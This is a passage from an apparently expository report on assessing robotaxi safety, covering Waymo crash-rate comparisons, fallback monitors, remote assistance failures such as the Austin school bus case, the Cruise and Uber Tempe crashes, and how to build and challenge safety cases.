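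The US road safety regulator estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of property-damage-only crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises human drivers' injury crash rate by nearly half (1 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.47). Without this correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction uses a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the rate for serious injuries, so if some of those go unreported, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

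Location matters even more. Waymo's human rate for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so a company could make its cars look about four times as safe by comparing their crash rate in Phoenix with that of human drivers in San Francisco. Time of day also affects the risk, but Waymo's figures cannot adjust for it because public mileage data are yearly averages. Some of Waymo's advantage may also come from driving more on slow streets. In the insurance institute's sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, although the speed limit was missing for about a quarter of the human crashes.

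A simpler mistake is to compare a robotaxi fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a robotaxi hits another company's car, the robotaxi's owner counts one crashed vehicle and only the robotaxi's miles, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Using 1.9 would overstate the robotaxi's crash rate relative to human drivers by about 75%.

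Empty cars complicate the injury figures because nobody inside can be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample had no occupants. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied driverless crashes from several companies that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow truck. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Among occupied driverless cars, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

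Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%. This is a good answer, because empty seats make crashes less harmful but cannot explain the large drop in violent ones.

### Who does the counting

The companies report these crashes to the federal government and write the descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort the descriptions and found that their wording affected the results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions. At least 18% of the descriptions of crashes in which an airbag inflated mentioned nothing that would have made the crash worth reporting to the police.

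Some biases work against the companies. The companies often tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight, so counting towed vehicles overstates the severity of their crashes.

Waymo relies on police reports instead of its own descriptions to identify serious injuries, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the count would double to six, and the reduction would still be about 90%.

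Several groups have compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. The intervals below for Waymo's figures and the insurance claims do not include uncertainty in the human rate. The other two intervals come from Teoh and colleagues.

| Source | Driverless miles | Event counted | Waymo's count | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crash with serious injury or death | About 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
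| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crash with any reported injury | About 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Crash a reasonable person would report to police | 64 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | Crash with non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claim | 2 | 92% (71–99%) |

The institute's 68% is lower than Waymo's 95%, but it includes many minor crashes. Their figures for injuries are almost the same. This agreement is valuable because the institute chose its own human comparison, although its researchers also had to rely on the companies' descriptions and Waymo's mileage.

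Its results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, when humans would have had 1.9. The interval runs from about 87% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many. By June 2026, with 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

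The small reduction in San Francisco is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that it may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The choice of area probably matters too, because the institute compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Those drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71, or about 4.6 before its correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the two sources' rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles are almost identical, so the difference lies mainly in how each represents San Francisco.

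If Waymo used the institute's wider area and kept its own correction, its reduction in injury crashes there would be about 64% instead of 90%. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because it's fairer to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same streets. But the difference is large enough that outsiders should repeat the calculation, and Waymo publishes the data they would need.

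The insurance figures come from a study led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, as summarised by Jang (2026) in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, respectively 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers in the same areas. Claims are a useful check because the injured person, not the car company, decides whether to make one. However, they mostly leave out crashes for which Waymo was clearly not responsible, so they don't measure its overall crash rate.

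The same study tested whether Waymo's cars look safer only because they are new. Compared with recent human-driven models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, almost as large as before, so vehicle age explains very little of the difference.

None of this applies to other robotaxi companies. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for IIHS to count, but it did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, says the current reporting system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its miles by month and place.

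### Same software, same domain, independent events

All these calculations treat the record as repeated trials of one system under one set of conditions. Waymo accumulated its 271 million miles over many software releases, and Jang argues that each release changes the risk. If miles from earlier releases didn't count, the 3/*n* rule would require a new release to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was safer than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than four weeks, but a smaller company might need years.

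The record also covers only the places and weather in which the cars have driven. Its cities get hardly any snow, so it provides no evidence about winter driving in Denver, one of Waymo's newest cities. Even among cities already in service, results from one apply only partly to another. When Jang estimated crash rates for four cities from federal data, the best estimate for each city put only 12% to 46% of the weight on that city's own record and the rest on data from the other cities.

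Conservative Bayesian inference can give older evidence partial weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car tested in winter and then used in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in no more than one situation in 10,000 in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for only as much as about 120 summer situations without one.

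Even a small doubt about the new conditions can add millions of miles to the driving required. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers there. In a second city, the car needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% sure that the city is no more dangerous than the first, and 170 million if the assessor is only 80% sure.

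The third assumption, independence, fails when one cause, such as a faulty map or a power cut, affects many cars. If failures always came in groups of four, a clean record of *n* miles would show only that groups occur at a rate below 3/*n*. The bound on individual failures would be 12/*n*, so the developer would need four times as many miles to make the same claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures also require more additional testing than the same number spread out. Engineers should therefore count crashes from one faulty map as one event when they calculate the uncertainty in the rate.

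## Testing the fallbacks and the people behind the system

A service record provides little evidence about rare emergencies, when a human operator matters most. When an autonomous system cannot continue, a fallback has to take over, which may be a simpler controller, a safe stop or a remote operator. A fallback may act only a few times a year, so assessors have to trigger it deliberately to find out whether it works.

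### A simple controller that can take over

A run-time monitor is a separate component that watches the system during operation and triggers the fallback. In the Simplex architecture, a common design, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, with a simple, verified controller as backup. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) explains that the backup takes over whenever the system approaches the limit of what the backup can keep safe.

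If a car's backup controller only brakes, that limit is the stopping distance. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, it is

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², needs

15 × 0.3 + 15² ÷ (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 ≈ 23 metres

The backup must therefore start braking before an obstacle in the car's path is 23 metres away. The monitor needs a larger threshold because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the main controller could accelerate the car at 3 m/s² between checks, the threshold rises to 25.6 metres. The monitor switches to the backup, which brakes immediately, if waiting for the next check could leave too little room to stop.

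With this design, engineers have to prove that the monitor detects the danger and that the backup can stop the car, but not that the complex controller never makes a mistake. Both proofs depend on assumptions that need testing. For example, the same car might brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road and need 42 metres to stop. If the monitor still used the dry-road distance of 23 metres, the car would hit the obstacle at about 10.6 m/s (24 mph).

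The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it uses the same cameras and vision software as the main controller, it will miss the same pedestrians. Checking the main system's confidence score does not solve this, because a learned model can assign high confidence to wrong outputs in unfamiliar conditions. Grosvenor and colleagues report that in nuclear plants, the main worry about digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to design the backup differently, which for a car could mean giving the monitor its own radar.

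A missed alarm is a danger that the monitor fails to detect. Suppose the main controller creates a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of these. If the two fail independently, a dangerous situation goes undetected once in a million hours. But if a tenth of the dangerous situations arise in fog that blinds both, the monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% in total, and one goes undetected about every 92,000 hours.

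False alarms are also dangerous, because they make the car brake hard unnecessarily. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per million checks, the car brakes needlessly about every 28 hours, or 360 times for every real danger. Engineers could require three alarms in a row before braking to filter out brief sensor errors, but this would delay braking by 0.2 seconds and add 3 metres to the stopping distance.

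Assessors can measure missed alarms by replacing the main controller with one designed to make mistakes. To measure false alarms, they need many hours of ordinary driving, during which the monitor can record its alarms while disconnected from the brakes.

A monitor can check decisions as well as distances. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes one for drones that search for missing people. When a drone finds a clue, such as a pair of broken glasses, a language model assesses whether it is relevant and proposes where to search next. The proposed location could be the wrong place to search even if the drone can fly there safely.

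A separate probability model checks the proposed plan. For each location, it estimates how likely it is that the missing person could have walked there since the last sighting, and how strongly nearby features such as trails and shorelines tend to attract lost people. It then multiplies the two estimates. If an elderly man who walks at 2 kilometres per hour was last seen an hour ago, a plan to search 6 kilometres away gets a low score. Another check estimates how much time and battery power the plan would use. If the plan fails these checks, it goes to a human.

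This check can also be wrong, for instance if the man accepted a lift. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues point out that engineers have mature standards for physical limits, such as keeping a drone inside a permitted area, but no comparable guidance for validating checks on decisions.

The backup also has to suit the job. A car can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and software that stops renewing prescriptions could leave a patient without heart medicine. When stopping is unsafe, the backup must be able to continue a reduced version of the work until someone takes over.

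### Stopping somewhere safe

A minimal risk condition is the stable state that a system should reach when it cannot continue, such as a car being parked. Assessors need to test whether the system reaches that state and whether it is safe once there.

Testers can trigger the fallback at inconvenient moments, such as when the vehicle is in a tunnel or the middle lane of a fast road, or just after a tyre has burst. They should also cut the radio link. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, says that if nobody answers a lorry's request for help, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. This assumes that the lorry can find a safe place without that help.

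The second part depends on where the car stops and for how long. In a hypothetical example, a car stopped in a traffic lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of being hit by another vehicle. If a crew takes 30 minutes to arrive, the total risk is about 0.3%. Pulling over carries a 0.02% risk of a collision on the way and another 0.03% while the car waits at the roadside. That makes pulling over six times as safe, but only if the roadside is safe. In August 2025, an autonomous vehicle got stuck near a grass fire in California and nobody could redirect it remotely. A police officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

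In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. He says a car has arguably not earned its Level 4 classification if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. This demand is sensible because a company could otherwise count almost any stop as a success.

### The Cruise crash

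The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 shows how a fallback can cause harm. A robotaxi hit a pedestrian and stopped, but it then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Engineers hired by Cruise's owner, General Motors, found three errors that led the car to move, according to Carrier Management (2024). The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had hit her and got its own position wrong. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

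Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side collision, so a test that checked only whether the car reached the roadside would have passed the car. But after a collision with a pedestrian, even a 5% chance that someone is under the car makes moving much more dangerous than staying put and accepting a 0.3% risk of being hit by another vehicle. Assessors who stage such a collision with a dummy should vary the point of impact, so that the car sometimes misjudges what happened, and check that it still stays where it is.

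Cruise did not give regulators a full account of the second movement. Early on, it told some of them only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to Fortune (2024). In meetings, Cruise played or tried to play a video that included the dragging but did not mention the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems kept some officials from seeing that part. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

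Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise later agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

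Cruise lost the regulators' trust because of the omission, which also deprived them of the most important evidence about the fallback. An official who heard only that the car had stopped would have concluded that the fallback had worked. A crash report should therefore cover everything the vehicle does until rescuers have finished.

### Asking a person for help

Most of Waymo's remote assistants are deciders in Koopman's terms. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer questions sent by a car instead of watching it, and the car can use or reject their answers. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. These 70 include the Event Response Team, which deals with crashes and emergency services. Only this team, based in the United States, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends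 use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus it had correctly stopped for. At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, approached from the opposite direction, stopped as Texas law requires, and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

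The car behaved correctly until a human assistant responded to its query. The assistant worked in Michigan, and Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a driver's licence, so unfamiliarity with American roads is an unlikely explanation. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

By then, Waymo had already installed the software fix from its December 2025 recall of 3,067 vehicles. But the 12 January violation involved a person's mistake as well as the software. Testing the new software on pictures of school buses could have missed this failure. Testers need to use real buses and have assistants respond to the car's requests for help under ordinary working conditions.

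Moving the car also requires stronger evidence than keeping it where it is. Waiting unnecessarily behind a bus delays the trip by a minute or two, whereas driving on could kill a child. One solution is to require two assistants to agree before the car moves. If each wrongly answers "No" 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 2,500 cases. But they would see the same video, so glare that hid the bus's lights from one would probably hide them from the other.

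Waymo cars passed school buses again two days later and on 25 March. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. By November 2026, when NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, the district had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal.

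*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, explains that most reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras, while Atlanta relied on witnesses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars had passed school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do. Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid school buses until it had a fix that worked.

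### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived so quickly that a backlog developed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

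More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes during the power cut, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Some emergency workers waited up to 53 minutes to reach a company by phone, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

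A hypothetical company shows how a well-staffed desk can become overwhelmed. It has 1,000 cars on the road, and each asks for help once every two hours. Each request takes an assistant one minute on average, so the work would keep

1,000 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 60 ≈ 8.3 assistants

busy. The company employs 12 at a time. If the requests are independent, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about three seconds.

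Then the power fails, and each moving car asks for help three times an hour. The 12 assistants can answer 720 requests an hour, but 1,000 moving cars would send 3,000. Cars start to queue, and a waiting car sends no new requests. After 20 minutes, nearly half the fleet is standing still. The queue stops growing when the moving cars send only as many requests as the assistants can answer:

720 ÷ 3 = 240 moving cars

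The other 760 cars are waiting for help. The average wait has risen from three seconds to about an hour, although each moving car requests help only six times as often as before.

To meet the full demand, the company would need at least 50 assistants working at once, or it could make the cars ask less often. Waymo did a version of the latter when it began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. But it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, so it needs to test whether the cars handle those junctions equally well without asking.

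The order in which requests are answered also matters. If a car blocking an ambulance is number 700 in the queue, it will wait almost an hour unless the company can move it to the front. Smith suspects that companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate and can make delays worse. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so particular cars had to move first. Answering each car's request separately would not solve this.

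Other services can become overloaded in the same way. If prescribing software loses access to its drug-interaction database, it may refer every patient to a doctor on the same morning. A clinic that normally receives 20 referrals a day could receive 2,000.

In September 2026, California passed SB 1246, which addresses some of these problems. From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. They must also send local technicians to crashes and tell cities where their cars are during a fleet-wide failure, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). However, the communications capacity is of little use if a company has too few people to handle the sessions.

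Earlier drafts would have set minimum staffing levels. One required a remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, according to the California Legislature, and another required one for every five. Under the second ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 workers on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. A fixed ratio is easy to enforce, but most of those workers would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day. It would be better to require companies to show, in a realistic drill, that they can answer a surge in requests within a set time.

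### Advice or driving

Robotaxi companies say that their remote assistants only advise the cars. The best argument for this view is that an assistant who is not watching cannot be expected to brake for a child. The companies also say that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Similarly, Aurora's lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a vehicle that follows a fixed line, like a tram, so its driver decides only when to stop and go at traffic lights. The company moves the driver to a remote office and replaces the pedals with two buttons, marked "stop" and "go". Later it automates most of the decisions, so that the vehicle contacts the driver only when it cannot tell whether a light is red. Finally, without changing the technology, the company renames the driver a "remote assistant" and announces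 that only the machine drives. Koopman sees no clear step at which the person stopped being responsible for pressing "go" at a red light.

In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote worker had given it a wrong command. A moped rider lost control and fell, but there was no contact with the car and nobody reported an injury.

The distinction also matters to anyone who is hurt. A victim can sue a careless driver, and often the driver's employer, for negligence. Koopman writes that if the law treats the machine as the only driver, the victim has to show that the product was defective, and that such a case is more expensive and harder to win.

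Assistants should have a duty of care for the answers they give, but not for dangers that nobody showed them. It would also be unfair to put all the blame on an assistant who had a few seconds to answer and a poor camera view, when the company chose the question, the screen and the staffing.

Assessors can test the companies' factual claim by deliberately giving a car wrong answers. On a test track, they could tell it 100 times that a school bus has no active signals when its signals are on, and count how often it drives on. If the car rejects 99 of these answers, the claim is largely true. In Austin, the car accepted the wrong answer.

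### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistants. None would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In a letter published with Aurora's, May Mobility argues that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and that the companies' figures would not be comparable.

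That is a reason to explain the figures, not to withhold them, because nobody outside the company can check its staffing without them. Waymo's published numbers allow only a rough upper limit. If all 3,000 cars are on the road, 70 assistants can give each car at most

70 × 60 ÷ 3,000 = 1.4 minutes of help per hour

Outsiders do not know whether the cars normally need a tenth of this or nearly all of it, so they cannot tell how large a surge the assistants could handle.

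The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an assistant. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where half its assistants work. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, so the 300-millisecond figure is directly relevant to them.

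For a stopped car, the assistant's thinking time usually matters more than network latency. Suppose the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way and the assistant needs five seconds to understand the scene. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second moves 27.5 metres before the answer arrives. Network delay accounts for only 2.5 metres of that. The car should therefore check that the scene has not changed before it acts on the answer.

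Markey's office also objects that Waymo's overseas assistants need a local driver's licence but not an American one. An assistant who has never driven in Texas may not know when to stop for a school bus there. A US licence would be only weak evidence that they do, since rules differ between states and the assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan. Testing every assistant on the traffic rules where the cars drive would address the concern more directly.

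### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are often a poor fallback for machines. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. Someone who rarely does a job loses skill at it, but taking over in an emergency requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training. People are also bad at watching a screen for long periods when almost nothing happens.

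Remote assistance avoids some of these problems. Assistants do not have to watch continuously, and someone who answers questions from dozens of cars may see more unusual situations in a month than a driver sees in years. But assistants have not followed the events that led to a question. Koopman also expects people to make mistakes when they are suddenly put into a dangerous situation under time pressure.

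Assistants can also start answering out of habit. If "go" were the right answer to 99 requests out of 100, an assistant who always pressed "go" would be right 99% of the time but would send the car into danger whenever the right answer was "stop".

Assessors should therefore test the staff in these ways:

- They mix recorded cases with known answers into the assistants' normal work, include many rare dangers, and report errors separately for "stop" and "go".
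- They measure the time from the car's request to a correct answer, including the queue, and report the slowest 1% as well as the average.
- They repeat the tests at night and at the end of a shift. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, so results from the first hour may be too optimistic.
- They freeze the video or remove a camera view, and check whether the assistant says the picture is inadequate or guesses.
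- They test knowledge of local rules, such as when drivers must stop for a school bus.
- They ask a firefighter to call the emergency line and measure how long it takes to get a car moved.
- They make hundreds of simulated cars ask for help at once, without warning the staff.

Staff who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, so the recorded cases should look like ordinary requests. By the rule of three, a test needs about 300 stopped school bus cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that assistants miss fewer than 1% of them. A company can spread these cases across its staff, but a good combined result does not show that every assistant is competent.

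The company also needs a drill in which the cars cannot reach any remote staff. Smith points out that if the San Francisco power cut had disabled all wireless communications, the cars could not have received any remote help. On a closed course, assessors can cut every link to a group of cars at once, switch off the traffic lights and send an ambulance through. The cars then have to clear a path and find safe places to stop by themselves.

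## Building and challenging the safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated domain. It connects results such as an exam grade, a simulated crash rate and the outcome of a drill with remote assistants. These measure different things, so they can't simply be added up to decide whether the system is fit for its role. The developer has to explain why each result matters, which gives other people specific reasoning to challenge.

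### Claims, evidence and doubts

The author starts with a top claim, such as "this robotaxi service is acceptably safe on these streets", and divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true. The author keeps dividing until a test, an analysis or a record can support each claim directly. The author also lists the assumptions, for example that the city maintains its road signs, and any doubts people have raised, with an answer to each.

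*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a reusable pattern for the top of the argument. The top claim covers the system's whole working life and has two parts. The system must be safe inside its operating domain, and it must remain safe outside it, whether a person has taken over or the system has left the domain by accident. For the first part, whoever writes the safety case has to show that the developer has identified the dangerous situations and that the system's rules for safe operation deal with them.

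If a car passes tests for all 200 dangers on a list, the results support the claim that it can handle the dangers it will meet, but only if the list is nearly complete. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want a separate argument for confidence in the list. The argument might draw on who compiled the list, which incident reports they used and how many new dangers the last month of testing revealed.

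A safety case can also leave substantial doubt about its top claim even when every sub-claim has good evidence, because small doubts accumulate. If the top claim needs ten sub-claims and the author is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰), assuming the doubts are independent.

### What the main guides require

SACE, from the University of York, guides a safety case author through 31 activities in eight stages, from describing the operating domain to verifying the finished system. In one stage, the author has to show that the system recognises the domain's boundary, can cross it safely and has a strategy for keeping risk low outside it. SACE does not define "sufficiently safe", so the author has to take a definition from elsewhere. Its activities end when the system enters service, although its top-level claim covers the system's whole life.

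For components that learn from examples, SACE relies on another York guide, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). AMLAS requires the author to trace a component from its safety requirements through its data, training and testing to its installation in the system. For a pedestrian detector, the author might turn "stop before hitting anyone" into a distance at which the detector must recognise a person. The author then has to show that the training images include people in wheelchairs and people at night, and that the developers did not train the detector on the images used for the final test.

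UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is closer to a long checklist. Koopman led the work on it. The safety case has to cover topics such as maintenance, misuse by passengers and software updates, and its author must justify leaving out any required topic. The standard also requires an independent assessment and measurements in service that show whether the claims still hold. Like SACE, it does not set a minimum level of safety.

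The guides are most useful together. A checklist helps authors catch hazards they might overlook, such as a car wash, where water and brushes can knock a sensor out of place. Authors who have covered every topic but haven't explained how their answers support the top claim can use an argument pattern to do so.

### Arguing that a car stops for school buses

In an invented example, a company's robotaxis meet 500 stopped school buses on each of 180 school days, or 90,000 a year. The company claims that its cars will illegally pass a bus no more than ten times a year. This part of its safety case has three sub-claims:

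| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its flashing lights | 100,000 recorded encounters, with no bus missed |
| The car stops in time | On wet and dry roads, the car needs at least 5 metres less to stop than the distance at which it recognises a bus |
| The car waits until the lights go off, unless a remote assistant reports that they are not flashing | 300 test questions, which assistants answered without an error |

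The company also assumes that the lights work and that bus drivers use them. By the rule of three, 100,000 encounters without a miss are compatible with up to about three missed buses a year, so the first row seems to leave some margin. But two doubts would defeat the argument.

One doubt is whether the assistants answer accurately enough. In Austin, an assistant's wrong answer has already sent a car past a bus. If the cars ask about one bus in ten, the assistants receive 9,000 questions a year. Three hundred error-free answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 1%, or 90 illegal passes a year. The company would need about 3,700 error-free answers to bring that limit down to the seven passes left in its yearly allowance. Alternatively, it could change the car so that an assistant can tell it to keep waiting but cannot tell it to go. Cars would then get stuck behind a broken-down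 bus with its lights on, and the company would need evidence that a crew could free them quickly.

The other doubt is about where the 100,000 encounters came from. Suppose the company found them by searching its recordings with the same vision software that drives the car. If the software had failed to recognise a bus, that encounter would not be in the sample, so the count of missed buses would be zero however bad the software was. Collecting a million encounters the same way would not help. The company could answer the doubt by getting the buses' location records from the school district, identifying every time one of its cars met a stopped bus, and checking what the car did.

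The company should keep both doubts in the written case after answering them. A later software update might again let assistants tell the car to go, and the engineers making the change would need to know why someone had removed that option.

### How safety cases go wrong

Whoever writes a safety case usually works for the company that wants to release the system, and can choose which evidence to include. Suppose a developer compares its system with human operators on 20 measures, and the system is no better on any of them. If each measure independently has a 5% chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. An assessor can ask for the test plan, dated before the results, and check whether any planned tests are missing from the case.

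Developers can also be selective in what they compare a system against. For example, Waymo's model of a human driver in the Santa Monica crash probably started at the same speed as the Waymo car.

A safety case can also fail when someone uses the system outside the domain the case covers. Suppose a company has a sound case for treating adults' acne with software, then opens the service to 15-year-olds because the condition is the same. The evidence includes no teenagers, who might answer questions differently with a parent beside them. The case still holds for adults, but it no longer covers everyone who uses the service.

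Some authors offer a large number of tests in place of an argument. "The system passed 10,000 tests" is useful evidence only if the author explains how the team chose the cases, what would have counted as a failure and which claim a failure would have disproved. For example, if medical software was tested on 10,000 patients and none had kidney disease, the number of tests is no reason to trust it with patients who have the disease.

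Authors can also describe a safeguard without saying who has to keep it working, and nobody may then notice when it stops working.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and could not predict their path. The safety driver was distracted.

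In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) used the NTSB's report on the crash to find out whether an ordinary safety analysis would have identified everyone whose decisions mattered. They drew a bow-tie diagram, which has a dangerous event in the middle, barriers to prevent it on the left and barriers to limit the harm on the right. The barriers included object recognition, emergency braking and the safety driver.

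Several of these barriers were weak or missing. Uber had suppressed some warnings because there were too many false alarms. Its engineers had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The company had gone from two safety drivers to one after making the controls easier for one person to use, and it did not adequately check whether that person was paying attention.

The diagram included only Uber, the safety driver and the emergency services. It left out the regulators, who had not required Uber to assess its system's safety, and the company directors, who had put pressure on staff to deliver. Ryan Conmy and colleagues then listed 17 findings from the NTSB's report and linked each to a role. Of the 11 findings that the NTSB treated as contributing to the death, six concerned Uber, three regulators or lawmakers, one the safety driver and one the pedestrian. When they wrote the paper,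 only the safety driver faced legal action, and Uber had settled privately with the pedestrian's family.

A rough calculation shows why removing the second driver needed its own argument. If each driver is inattentive 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are inattentive 0.25% of the time. With one driver, nobody is watching 5% of the time, or 20 times as often. Easier controls would not make up for this inattention, because they help only when the driver is watching.

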